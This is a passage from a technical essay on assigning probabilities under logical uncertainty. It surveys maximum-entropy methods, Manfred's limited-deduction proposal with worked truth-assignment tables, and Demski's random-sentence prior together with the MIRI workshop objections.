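In *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, Grove, Halpern and Koller trace the origins of an older method to Bernoulli and Laplace. For a population of N individuals, the method treats all worlds as equally likely, keeps those that fit the information, and calculates the fraction of them in which a statement is true. The person's degree of belief in the statement is the limit of this fraction as N grows.

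In one medical example, a doctor knows that all patients with hepatitis have jaundice, that about 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that about 25 percent of all patients have blue eyes. Eric is a child with jaundice. The method gives a probability of 0.8 that he has hepatitis, and his being a child makes no difference. It gives 0.25 for blue eyes and 0.2 for both together, because nothing in the information links the two. The percentages are approximate because if exactly 80 percent of patients with jaundice had hepatitis, the number of patients with jaundice would have to be a multiple of five. The method allows each percentage a small tolerance, which shrinks to 0 after N has grown.

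Equal probabilities over worlds trivially have the greatest entropy. Grove and colleagues connect them with a different and much smaller entropy calculation. If the language mentions only properties of single individuals, then k properties divide the population into 2ᵏ kinds, and the information limits the share of each kind. Nearly all the worlds that fit the information have shares close to the ones with maximum entropy, by the same count as in Wallis's argument about grains. For "every U is V", three kinds remain, and in nearly all large populations each makes up about a third. A doctor can often find the answer by maximising entropy over a few kinds of patient, without counting worlds.

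The connection fails for relations between individuals, such as "was infected by". The shares of the different kinds are no longer enough to describe a world, because it also matters who infected whom, so a person can't simplify the problem to a handful of kinds. Grove and colleagues suspect that maximum entropy "has no role whatsoever in this case". Their suspicion is compatible with the theorems of Landes and colleagues, some of which cover relations, because those theorems concern entropy over complete worlds.

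### Nothing learned from instances

Suppose now that the person has no premises, and so holds the fair-coin distribution. Like Jaynes's poorly informed robot, they learn nothing from what they observe. Even after a million U's in a row, they still assign probability 1/2 to the next object being U.

The problem is even worse for the statement "everything is U". Its probability cannot exceed 1/2ⁿ for any n, so it is 0, and conditioning on observations can never raise a probability of 0. The fair-coin distribution gives every statement that mentions no particular object a probability of either 0 or 1. For example, "something bears R to everything" has probability 0, and "everything bears R to something" has probability 1. A person who set out to assume nothing is therefore completely certain about every general question they can state in the language.

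This certainty makes calculation easier, though it does not come from the premises. Suppose a premise gives "object 2 is U, or everything is R" a probability of 0.9. Since "everything is R" has probability 0 beforehand, the method drops it and gives "object 2 is U" a probability of 0.9. For a large class of premises, this replacement leaves only statements about particular objects, and the person can finish with an ordinary truth table. In one of Williamson's examples, four premises reduce to a table with eight rows, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.675.

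The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had built learning into inductive logic itself. In his system, after k observed objects of which m were U, the next is U with probability

(m + λ/2)/(k + λ),

where λ is a number that the reasoner chooses. If λ is 0, the probability equals the observed frequency. If λ is infinite, it stays at 1/2, as it does under the fair-coin distribution. For λ = 2, ten U's in a row raise it to 11/12. Williamson objects that Carnap gave little guidance on choosing λ. Learning about the next object also doesn't guarantee learning about all of them. With λ = 2, the probability that the first n objects are all U is 1/(n + 1), so "everything is U" still has probability 0.

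Williamson's own answer is that learning from a sample belongs to statistics and should happen before anyone maximises entropy. The person first uses the sample to find a confidence interval, a range they are prepared to accept as containing the true frequency. For each unobserved object, they then add a premise that its probability lies in that range. If the range is 0.7 to 0.8, maximising entropy gives the next object a probability of 0.7, the permitted value closest to 1/2. Williamson compares this with deductive logic, where finding the right premises can also take a lot of work that the logic does not describe. Separating the two steps also lets a statistician take the order of the observations into account when it matters, which Carnap's formula never does.

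This answers the objection that the person can never learn, but the result depends on how cautious they are. If 75 of 100 observed objects are U, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.83, and the person gives the next object a probability of 0.67 of being U. A 99 percent interval is wider and gives about 0.64. Requiring more confidence in the interval therefore moves the probability further from the observed frequency, and always towards 1/2.

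It also gives little support to general statements. After a thousand observed objects, all of them U, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit on the probability that an object is U is about 0.997. The maximal belief state treats the remaining objects as independent, each with that probability, so the chance that the next ten thousand are all U is about one in ten trillion. "Everything is U" still has probability 0. The person can believe it to some degree only with a premise that directly gives it a positive probability, like the 0.7 in the table.

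### Starting from a prior that can confirm laws

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, require this positive probability from the start. They work in higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties and functions as well as objects, and is expressive enough for ordinary mathematics. They want observed instances to be able to confirm a general statement, in the sense that its probability approaches 1 as more and more instances turn out to be true. For "everything is U", the probability after n favourable instances is

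P(everything is U) / P(the first n objects are U).

By Gaifman's condition the denominator falls towards the numerator as n grows. The ratio therefore approaches 1, unless the numerator is 0.

Hutter and colleagues prove more generally that a belief state can confirm every general statement that could be true in a suitable domain if and only if it satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives each such statement a positive probability. A domain is suitable, roughly, if any two different functions give different values for some argument that the language can name. They call the positive-probability requirement the Cournot condition, after Antoine Cournot's principle that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is 0. They also show that belief states satisfying both conditions exist for any language with countably many symbols.

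Such a belief state serves as the starting distribution. If the person has information that fixes the probabilities of some sentences, they update by minimising relative entropy, as with any other non-uniform starting distribution.

Suppose a person gives "everything is U" a probability of 1 percent and spreads the other 99 percent as the fair-coin distribution does. After seven U's in a row, the probability of "everything is U" rises to 56 percent, and after twenty it is above 99.9 percent. But over the first ten thousand objects, the entropy of their beliefs is about 100 bits lower than that of the fair-coin distribution, so by Williamson's ranking they assume more. A person with the maximal belief state for an empty set of premises cannot learn that a law holds.

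It seems better to give up the first of these, since no finite number of observations could justify complete certainty that "everything is U" is false. The person then has to decide how much probability to give each possible law, for example by favouring simpler ones. Minimising relative entropy does not settle this, because relative entropy only measures departures from a starting distribution already chosen.

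### Certainty about every theorem

None of these methods relaxes coherence. Hutter and colleagues define probability so that every valid sentence (one that is true under every interpretation) has probability 1. Williamson's definition has the same requirement, and in his logic anything that follows deductively from premises held with certainty is also certain. Swanson (2024) states a precise principle of indifference in *The Principles of Probability*, but the logic there also contains ordinary deduction.

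Adding a third property, W, and the premise "every V is W" to the example with U and V shows how the certainty arises. Each object then has four possible combinations of properties, and U, V and W have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. In all four combinations, an object that is U is also W, so "every U is W" has probability 1. The person doesn't have to infer this, because removing the worlds that violate the premises also removes every world in which some U is not W. If the premises are the axioms of arithmetic, which Hutter and colleagues' logic can express, the last digit of the trillionth prime is certain in the same way.

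Even Williamson's provision for contradictory premises assumes that people know what their premises imply. He recommends returning to the fair-coin distribution when no belief state satisfies the premises. But a person may need a long proof to discover that their premises contradict each other, and until then they can't tell whether the provision applies. They also can't always calculate the probabilities mechanically. Grove and colleagues report that once the language contains a relation between objects, no general procedure can determine even whether the limiting probability exists. These methods therefore accept premises written in logic, but a person can follow the methods only if they already know what the premises imply.

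## Using the results of computations as the information

The steps of a finished computation prove what the program prints, so the axioms of arithmetic determine the output of any program that halts, even before anyone runs it. Suppose there are twenty programs, each of which will eventually print 0 or 1. There are 2²⁰ conceivable combinations of outputs, about a million, and giving them equal probabilities would produce an entropy of 20 bits. But only one combination is consistent with the axioms, so the maximum entropy distribution assigns that combination probability 1 and has an entropy of 0. This is correct but useless as advice, because finding that combination requires running the programs or proving their outputs in some other way.

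The forum post *A Limited But Better Than Nothing Way To Assign Probabilities to Statements* illustrates the difficulty with a pile of pennies. A friend wants to arrange N pennies in a rectangle, which is impossible if N is prime. She would like to start with a moderate probability that N is prime, raise it when she notices that N is odd, and raise it again when she finds that the digits don't add up to a multiple of three. But if she counts 53 pennies, coherence requires her to be almost certain that N is prime before she has tested anything, because 53 is prime.

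Corfield (2001) argues that a Bayesian account of plausible reasoning in mathematics can work only if it drops the assumption of logical omniscience. But dropping coherence altogether would leave no probability theory to use, so each proposal below weakens coherence in a limited way.

### Coherence over what a person has examined

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967) starts from a bet on a remote digit of pi. A person who fully complied with the standard theory would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize for naming the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a dollar. A guess wins with probability 1/10, so computing the digit first is worth at most 90 cents, and anyone who would have to pay more should guess. A coherent person cannot make this comparison, because the computation is worth nothing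 by their own probabilities.

Hacking's remedy is to replace logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Each of the ten digits is then possible until the person finds out otherwise, so a calculation can teach them something just as an observation can. Haim Gaifman proposed a more formal version in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. He starts from a finite set of sentences that the person can consider, and requires the person's probabilities to respect an implication only if it has a proof that consists entirely of sentences from that set. As the set grows, the person has to respect more implications.

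The weaker standard blocks an argument that giving a false mathematical statement any probability is dangerous. LessWrong's entry on logical uncertainty describes a bet on whether the digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰ is odd. Either "odd" or "even" is false, and a false statement implies everything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. If the false statement has probability 1/2, the bet seems to be worth 500 million dollars. Under the weaker standard, this argument fails because the bettor has not proved the implication. The false statement implies a win only because it is false, so the bettor must refute the statement to prove the implication, and once it is refuted its probability is 0.

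Hacking and Gaifman give rules for which belief states are acceptable, but many belief states satisfy them. Someone who has worked out only that the trillionth prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 could follow these rules and still give 7 a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Maximum entropy offers a way to choose among the acceptable belief states.

### Deducing up to a limit

In *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, the forum contributor Manfred combines limited deduction with maximum entropy, building on an earlier post by Benja Fallenstein. The method has four steps:

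1. Deduce consequences of the axioms until some limit, such as ten seconds or a million steps. The results form the pool of proved results.
2. Treat each sentence as an atom, a unit that is simply true or false. "And", "or" and "not" keep their meanings, so "A and B" is true exactly when the atoms A and B both are.
3. List the truth assignments, each of which makes every atom either true or false, and remove those that conflict with the pool.
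4. Give the remaining truth assignments equal probabilities, since that distribution has the greatest entropy.

The second step allows for uncertainty. In formal notation, 1 + 1 = 2 is S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), where S(x) is the number after x. Anyone who understands the symbols can prove this quickly. But if time runs out first, they have to treat the equation as a string of symbols whose meaning they cannot use, and its probability depends only on what the pool contains about it. If the pool contains nothing about the equation, half of the truth assignments make it true, so its probability is 1/2.

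This method keeps all the laws of probability and weakens only the rule for implication. Normally, if A implies B, then P(A and B) must equal P(A). Here, that holds only if the person proved the implication before reaching the limit. The laws of probability then determine how the probabilities must relate to each other, but they don't set any values beyond the 0s and 1s fixed by deduction. The person chooses the remaining values by maximizing entropy, because they should not make up information.

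N atoms have 2ᴺ truth assignments, some of which are consistent with the pool of proved theorems. The probability of A is the fraction of those consistent assignments that make A true. Conditioning the fair-coin distribution on the pool gives the same result, so the order in which the person proved the theorems doesn't affect the final probabilities.

The post about the pennies reaches nearly the same method from different assumptions. Its reasoner is fully coherent, but the person who sets the problem hides most of arithmetic from the reasoner and supplies only a few chosen facts. The prime number theorem suggests the usual starting probability of 1/ln N that N is prime, or about 25 percent for 53. Noticing that N is odd doubles this to 50 percent, finding that it is not a multiple of 3 raises it to 76 percent, and finding that it is not a multiple of 5 raises it to 94 percent.

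The friend now has the gradual increase she wanted, but ruling out multiples of 7 as well would raise the probability to 110 percent. Only about 23 percent of all numbers pass all four tests, so the starting figure of 25 percent was too high for numbers this small. According to the post, its step from the prime number theorem to 1/ln N is not rigorous. A person who supplies facts by hand must check that they are consistent, whereas a pool of valid theorems is automatically consistent if arithmetic is.

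### Three sentences and a trillionth prime

Manfred's main example has three sentences, A, B and C, of which exactly one is true. The person proves this in stages. The table shows how many truth assignments remain after each theorem and the resulting probability of A.

| Theorem added to the pool | Surviving assignments | A is true in | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4 | 4/7 |
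| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The last theorem changes the probability of A even though it doesn't contain A. Before that theorem, the person had ruled out every assignment in which A is true together with another sentence, but not the one in which B and C are both true. A was therefore false in three of the remaining assignments and true in only one. Removing the assignment with both B and C leaves each sentence true in exactly one assignment, so A is again as probable as B or C.

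For the trillionth prime, the atoms are the ten sentences from "it ends in 0" to "it ends in 9". At first, the person has not even proved that these exclude each other.

| Proved so far | Surviving assignments | P(it ends in 3) | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 | 1/2 | 10 |
| At least one of the ten is true | 1,023 | 512/1,023 | 9.999 |
| No two of them are true | 10 | 1/10 | 3.32 |
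| 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 are wrong | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |

The first theorem rules out only the assignment in which all ten sentences are false, so it supplies just over a thousandth of a bit. The 45 proofs that two digits cannot both be right supply 6.68 bits in total, and ruling out six digits supplies another 1.32. Four worlds remain, the truth assignments in which the prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the person gives each a probability of 1/4, the value that seemed natural from the beginning. Three of these worlds are impossible, but nothing the person has proved rules them out.

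The proposal also needs a rule for acting on these probabilities. It makes little sense to ask how good things would be if the trillionth prime ended in 7, because it doesn't. Manfred's solution is to assign value only to the prize. Someone who wants a cookie for guessing the last digit needs only the probability that each guess wins it. They don't need an opinion about how good it would be for the prime to end in 7, just as someone betting on a coin need not care which side lands up.

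One advantage of this approach is that the person can act at any time. They can name a digit after a few milliseconds, when every sentence still has probability 1/2, and do better if they have longer. But betting on the early probabilities is risky. Before proving anything, the person would pay 50 cents for each of ten tickets, one per digit, that pay a dollar if that digit is right. They would spend $5 and get back exactly $1. A bookmaker could arrange this knowing only that each prime has one last digit. So proving the easy theorems first matters a great deal.

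### Valid theorems that mislead

Suppose A is the true sentence of the three. The person's probability for A falls from 4/7 to 2/5 and then to 1/4, although every theorem they have proved is valid. It ends at 1/3, still lower than the 1/2 they started with.

This is not a flaw in itself, because sound evidence about a die can also lower the probability of the face that comes up. Valid theorems never lower the probability of the complete truth assignment in which A is true and B and C are false, because they never remove it. Its probability rises at each stage, from 1/8 to 1/7, 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3. With a finite list of atoms, the person therefore never becomes certain of a falsehood.

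But they can come very close to it if they choose their theorems badly. Suppose someone is interested only in whether the trillionth prime ends in 3. They prove that at least one of the ten digits is right and that 3 excludes each of the other nine, but not that any of the other nine exclude each other. If 3 is right, all the other digits must be wrong, which leaves one assignment. If 3 is wrong, the other nine can be right or wrong in any combination except all wrong, which leaves 511. The probability of 3 is therefore 1/512, or about 0.2 percent. The probability of 7 is still 1/2, because 7 is right in 256 of the 512 assignments.

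The trillionth prime does end in 3, so this person has used ten valid theorems to become almost sure of the wrong answer. They would sell for one cent a ticket that pays a dollar if the last digit is 3. Someone else who did the same amount of work on 7 would give 7 a probability of 1/512 and 3 a probability of 1/2. The two know equally much about primes and disagree only because they were curious about different digits. Proving the theorems for the other 36 pairs of digits would bring them both to 1/10 for each digit, but in harder problems a person may run out of time at a stage like this and have no way of noticing.

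### Sentences that imply the answer

A person can also raise a probability without learning anything relevant. Suppose that n other atoms each imply A, and that the pool contains nothing else about them. If A is true, the n atoms can be true or false in any combination, which gives 2ⁿ assignments. If A is false, they must all be false, which gives one. So

P(A) = 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ).

One atom that implies A raises A's probability from 1/2 to 2/3, two raise it to 4/5, and ten raise it above 0.999. If A instead implies each of n atoms, the same count gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). This is especially troublesome for universal statements, because they imply an instance for every number.

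This can happen by accident. Let A be the sentence that the digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰ is below 5. If a person considers the five sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 4", and proves that each implies A, they give A a probability of 32/33, or 0.97. If they also prove that the five exclude each other, the probability falls to 6/7, and if they then prove that one of the five must hold when A is true, it falls to 5/6. It returns to 1/2 only when they treat the digits from 5 to 9 in the same way. The same problem arose with the coloured balls, where someone who distinguished more shades of green gave red a lower probability.

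Someone can also shift a probability on purpose by choosing what to prove. Let x be the whole number that a certain program prints, and let A be "x = 0". Let y₁ to y₁₀ be the numbers printed by ten other programs. The equation x² + y₁² = 0 can hold only if both numbers are 0, so it implies A, and the same is true of the corresponding equations for the other nine. Ten short proofs of these implications therefore raise the probability of A from 1/2 to more than 0.999, although none of them depends on how the first program works. Anyone who preferred the opposite conclusion could instead use (x − 1)² + y₁² = 0 and the nine corresponding equations, which imply that x is 1, and lower the probability of A to less than 0.001.

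This happens because the pool contains only part of what these equations mean. If the person adds the atoms "y₁ = 0" to "y₁₀ = 0" and proves that each equation holds exactly when both of its numbers are 0, then 1,024 assignments survive with A true and 1,024 with A false, so the probability returns to 1/2. The repair is easy here because the equations are simple. In general, a person might need a long proof to find out what else a sentence requires, and can't know in advance which missing theorems would matter.

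Adding an atom that no theorem mentions doesn't change P(A), because it doubles both the number of assignments where A is true and the number where A is false. The original proposal can therefore treat every sentence of arithmetic as an atom, and the probabilities then depend only on which theorems the person has proved. In a later restatement, *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, the person explicitly chooses a set of sentences and then which facts to prove about combinations of them.

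For a single theorem, at least the direction of the change does not depend on these choices. Learning that B implies A removes only possibilities in which A is false, so it can never lower the probability of A, whatever coherent probabilities the person started with. The list of atoms and the rest of the pool affect only the size of the increase. The mathematician George Pólya thought that in mathematics we can expect to learn from new information only whether to become more or less confident, not by how much. Corfield reports that Jaynes showed that one of Pólya's main reasons for this view was wrong. Still, the examples with pi and the ten equations suggest that Pólya's caution was sensible for probabilities of this kind.

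### Unequal weights and finer possibilities

One response is to start with unequal weights, so that the outcome depends less on how many sentences happen to support one conclusion. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* compares Manfred's method with two proposals that favour short sentences. Paul Christiano gives shorter sentences larger weights, then looks for the probabilities closest to those weights that satisfy the proved constraints. Because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1, a lone sentence about which nothing is known still gets 1/2. The weights matter only when there are several options of different lengths.

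Abram Demski's proposal uses a random process that draws sentences one at a time, short ones more often, and adds each to a list unless a quick check finds a conflict with the sentences already there. The probability of a sentence is the share of runs in which it ends up on the list. If exactly one of three sentences can be true, the first one drawn excludes the other two. When the process draws one of them twice as often as each of the others, their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, where maximum entropy would give 1/3 each. Favoring short sentences would also weaken the trick with the ten equations, since the process would usually draw "x = 0" or its negation before any of the longer equations.

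According to the post, all three methods rely on the same sort of proofs, which check whether sentences are consistent with each other, and the main difference is the weights. The weights help a reasoner learn from examples. But the post also raises the question of what information could tell us that longer sentences really are less likely, and I can't see anything in the pool that does. Like the reference measure for a continuous quantity, the weights may be a good assumption, but they are still an assumption unless someone can say what information they express.

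*On Learning to Prove* (2019) uses a result by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka instead of treating sentences as atoms. Hintikka showed how to rewrite any statement about all or some objects as a list of mutually exclusive possibilities. Each possibility describes which kinds of objects exist and how they are related, up to a certain level of detail. Some of these descriptions are contradictory, but this may become visible only when someone works them out in more detail. Until then, they can have positive probability. Two logically equivalent statements can therefore have different probabilities, which a limited reasoner needs.

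Here the vocabulary and the level of detail determine the possibilities, so inventing extra equations can't change the probabilities. The person still has to choose the vocabulary and how to divide probability among the possibilities. The number of descriptions grows extremely fast with the level of detail, so the method is hard to use for anything like the trillionth prime.

### The cost of counting

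The ten sentences about the trillionth prime have 1,024 truth assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly. A hundred sentences have about 10³⁰, and checking a billion of these per second would take 40 trillion years. The trillionth prime is only about 30 trillion, so a program that went through the numbers at the same speed would reach it in a little over eight hours. Checking truth assignments to avoid calculating the prime could therefore easily take much longer than calculating it.

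The person can often save work by ignoring sentences unconnected to the question. If the atoms divide into groups so that no theorem in the pool mentions atoms from two different groups, the number of surviving assignments is the product of the numbers for each group, and every group except A's cancels out of P(A). To find A's group, the person has to keep track of which atoms share a theorem with A, which atoms share a theorem with those, and so on. The indirect links matter, as in the example with A, B and C, where a theorem about B and C alone changed the probability of A. But the groups tend to grow as the person proves more theorems, and a single new theorem can join two large groups.

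No known method can quickly count the surviving truth assignments for every pool. This problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and almost nobody expects such a method to exist. Even checking whether P(A) is greater than 0 is hard, because it requires knowing whether any surviving assignment makes A true. That question is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including many scheduling and routing problems.

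In the discussion of the post about the pennies, its writer concedes that a reasoner who hides most of arithmetic from itself still has to respect "and", "or" and "not". It must therefore give probability 0 or 1 to some statements that nobody can settle in a reasonable time. So the proposal only reduces logical omniscience. The reasoner no longer has to know everything that follows from the axioms, but it must still know everything that follows from the pool by truth tables.

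This smaller requirement can bring back the original problem in full. Any program that runs for a fixed number of steps can be drawn as a circuit in which each wire carries a 0 or a 1. Suppose the person uses one atom for each wire, and the inputs are given. For each component of the circuit, they prove a short theorem, such as "wire 3 carries a 1 exactly when wires 1 and 2 both do". Each proof takes only a moment, even if there are a million of them. Together with the inputs, these theorems leave only one possible truth assignment, so the belief state has an entropy of 0 and assigns probability 1 to the correct output, although the person has never worked through the circuit from beginning to end.

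To remain uncertain about the output, the person would have to leave some of these trivial theorems out of the pool, and the proposal gives no reason to leave out one rather than another. This seems to me the most serious objection to the proposal. It was meant to describe someone who knows how a program works but hasn't had time to run it, yet it can require that person to be certain of the output.

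In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred (2015) makes a related criticism of methods that rely on proving outputs impossible. Such proofs can narrow down the answers to simple questions, but for complicated questions the search for proofs becomes as intractable as the computations it was meant to replace. In the comments, he says he still stands by his earlier statement of the problem of logical uncertainty but no longer quite approves of his solution. He had focused on what limited reasoners must do, and came to think that one could also look at what is a good idea for them to do.

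### What the pool leaves out

For a fixed list of atoms and a fixed pool, a person adds no unjustified logical information exactly when they rule out only the truth assignments that something they have proved rules out, and give all the others equal probability. For the trillionth prime, the pool supplies 8 of the 10 bits needed to settle all ten sentences. Giving 3 a probability of 0.4 and the other three digits 0.2 each lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.92, and nothing in the pool justifies the reduction.

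The worst-case argument for maximum entropy also applies here, but only if the forecaster's loss depends on the whole truth assignment. Suppose three assignments remain possible, as at the end of the example with A, B and C. Equal probabilities then guarantee a logarithmic loss of ln 3, while any other distribution risks a larger one. But if the loss depends only on whether A is true, the safest probability for A is 1/2 until the person proves or refutes A. The result of 1/3 is therefore safest only for someone whose loss also depends on B and C. So a person who chooses a list of atoms is also choosing which questions their belief state should be safe for.

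The exact meaning also leaves out how the person got this pool. The person who gave the digit 3 a probability of 1/512 knew that they had looked only for facts about 3, and that they would have found matching facts about 7 if they had looked for those instead. Anyone who kept this in mind would distrust the figure. But the pool contains only the theorems, so the method gives the same figure however they were chosen. Judy Benjamin had a similar problem with her radio message, because the right response depended on why headquarters had sent it.

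In principle, the person could condition on "I looked for theorems about 3 and found these" instead of on the theorems alone. They would then need to know how likely such a search was to succeed if the prime ended in 3, and how likely if it didn't. These are also probabilities about the results of computations they haven't carried out, so the method would need as inputs the same kind of probabilities it is meant to produce.

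A simpler precaution is to treat comparable sentences alike. Someone who proves that a last digit of 3 rules out the other digits can try to prove the same for each of the others before using the result. This works for last digits because it is obvious which sentences are comparable. With a list of unrelated conjectures, it is often impossible to tell whether the theorems in the pool favour one only because someone studied it more.

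## Checking the method on general statements and patterns

Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has no proof of it, but checks the even numbers from 4 to 100, finds that all 49 fit. They would normally then expect 102 to fit too, and take the conjecture more seriously. But if they treat each sentence as an atom and give equal probabilities to the surviving truth assignments, the 49 results raise neither the probability that 102 fits nor the probability that the conjecture is true.

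### Cases that never add up

In the comments on Manfred's proposal, Wei Dai asked how it handles statements that begin with "for all". Let U be the statement that every number has some property Q, and let Q(1), Q(2) and so on be its cases. U and its cases are all atoms, so each starts with probability 1/2. Suppose the person proves that U implies Q(1). This rules out the assignment in which U is true and Q(1) is false. U is true in one of the three remaining assignments, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

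If they prove that U implies n different cases, U's probability is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), calculated the same way as for any other sentence that implies n atoms. U can be false even if all n cases are true, because the exception may be some other number.

Proving the cases themselves brings the probability back up, but only to where it started.

| Cases that U provably implies | Cases also proved | P(U) |
|---|---|---|
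| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/1,025 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/2 |

A proof of Q(1) removes every assignment in which Q(1) is false, including the one that the implication had already removed. Someone who has proved both therefore has the same belief state as someone who has proved only Q(1), which on its own has no connection with U. Proving Q(1) raises the probability of U only because of the implication, and proving the implication had lowered that probability by the same amount.

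Dai also pointed out that the probability of U falls with more thinking time. Proving that U implies a case takes one line, while proving the case itself may take a long calculation, so the number of implied but unproved cases keeps growing. The probability of U then tends to 0 even if every case is provable. The person who has checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 100 gives it a probability of 1/2. If they notice that it also covers the next ten even numbers, but don't check them, their probability drops to 1/1,025.

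Manfred agreed that this looks odd but said it is the correct maximum entropy value. Ten cases can turn out in 1,024 ways, and only one of them has Q throughout. He added that people expect simple things rather than maximum entropy, and are often right. Another commenter argued that the count is misleading. Formulas written at random will regularly hold for every number, as "0 = 0 × (something with x in it)" does, so the share that always hold is not tiny. Manfred answered that his reasoner can't look inside a statement, and that gaining this ability would be a good reason to upgrade it.

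The reply's arithmetic is right, but the constraints leave out something the person knows, which is that all ten cases come from one formula. Maximum entropy treats claims as independent when it is given no link between them, so it treats the ten cases as separate coin tosses.

### A property of nine numbers in ten

Most patterns have exceptions. Suppose the person checks Q for 1,000 numbers picked at random from a range and finds that 900 have it. The natural probability that another number in the range has Q is about 0.9. But if nothing in the pool links the atoms, the new number has Q in half of the surviving assignments, so the method gives 0.5 whatever the 1,000 checks showed.

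If a person proves that exactly nine of ten particular numbers have Q, ten assignments remain possible, one for each possible exception. Each number has Q in nine of them, so equal weights give it a 0.9 probability of having Q. Equal weights let a person reason from a known frequency to a single number but never from a sample to a frequency, and a good replacement has to allow both inferences.

### Drawing short sentences first

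Abram Demski's random process was meant to help with learning from cases. It draws sentences at random, short ones more often, and lists those that don't contradict the list so far. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines an ideal version that runs forever and catches every contradiction. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is ever on the list.

These probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent list, so the process is certain to add it eventually. Once A is on the list, the process is also certain to eventually add every consequence of A.

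Cases now count in favour of a general statement, because the process may draw U early and settle all its cases at once. In the simplest version, the process always draws U or its negation before any case, each with probability 1/2, and if U is false it settles each case like a fair coin. The probability that three given cases all hold is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, so after checking them the person gives U a probability of 8/9. After checking ten cases, the probability is 1,024/1,025. Under maximum entropy, the same person's probability for U rose from 1/9 to 1/2 after three cases, and from 1/1,025 to 1/2 after ten.

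No program can tell in general whether a list of sentences is consistent, so nobody can run the process exactly. Demski's approximation runs it many times, searches for contradictions for a limited time, and removes the latest sentence if it finds a contradiction. Each run gets more time than the one before, and the share of runs that reach A before "not A" approaches the probability of A. If U has a proof too long to find in the time allowed, the approximation treats U like any unproved sentence, and U's probability still tends to rise with the number of confirmed cases. Demski says that making this precise would need further assumptions.

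He also says that the probability of U does not go to 1, however many cases the person confirms. This is because first-order logic, which he uses, can't rule out objects beyond those named by 0, 1, 2 and so on. A consistent list can contain Q(0), Q(1) and every other case, and also "something lacks Q". The process produces such lists with positive probability, and confirming more cases doesn't rule them out.

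### When short descriptions look like exceptions

In December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held a workshop on what a mathematician with a finite memory should believe before proving anything. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* lists four properties the participants wanted. According to one, someone who learns that 90 percent of a long series of statements are true should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless logical constraints require a different value. Paul Christiano had noticed that Demski's process fails this requirement.

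Suppose exactly 90 percent of the first 10¹⁰⁰ numbers have Q, and nothing else is known about Q. In Hahn's account, the process flips a fair coin for each number it comes to until it has used up the 10⁹⁹ exceptions, which takes about 2 × 10⁹⁹ flips, and must then give Q to all the rest. If it came to the numbers in random order, each would have a probability of 0.9. But it tends to reach numbers with short descriptions first, and those get about 0.5, so the process in effect predicts that half of them are exceptions, although only a tenth of all numbers are. Hahn's example of such a number is the last hundred digits before the decimal point of π × 7^(7^(7^7)), which has a very short description for its size.

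A commenter in the forum discussion *Results from MIRI's December workshop* objected that this isn't conditioning. If the person generates complete lists first and then throws away those with the wrong frequency, the remaining lists are equally likely and every number gets probability 0.9. With three atoms a, b and c of which exactly one is true, Hahn's procedure gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when it draws them in that order, while proper conditioning gives each 1/3.

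The reply was that the process can also draw the sentence q, "exactly one of a, b and c is true". For example, it might settle a first, then q, then b and c.

- With probability 1/4, a and q are both true, and b and c must be false.
- With probability 1/4, a is false and q is true, and then b or c is true with equal chances.
- In all other runs q is false.

Given q, the probability of a is now 1/2, and b and c get 1/4 each, even with proper conditioning. q is equally likely whichever way the process settles a, so learning q gives no information about a. The same is true for Q of any number that the process settles before the statement about frequencies.

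Another participant thought the problem was less serious than it looked, because the person would mostly rely on short rules, such as "every number has Q except the multiples of ten". These are far more probable than lists that settle 10⁹⁹ numbers one at a time. This is a fair answer if Q follows a short rule. When asked about a sequence that is irregular throughout, the participant conceded that cases with short descriptions might still end up closer to 50 percent.

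Hahn lists some possible repairs, none of them finished. Christiano suggested returning to something like maximum entropy by choosing the coherent belief state that maximises an entropy-like sum over all sentences, with shorter sentences weighted more heavily. Hahn thought it more promising to change the information, so that the person learns that a case drawn with the process's bias toward short descriptions has Q with probability 90 percent. However, the language cannot express that bias without new symbols.

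### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant modified the process so that it draws programs. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process adds the whole list if it is consistent with the sentences already added. Arithmetic needs infinitely many axioms in first-order logic, but a short program can print them all, so the process can add the whole theory in a single draw.

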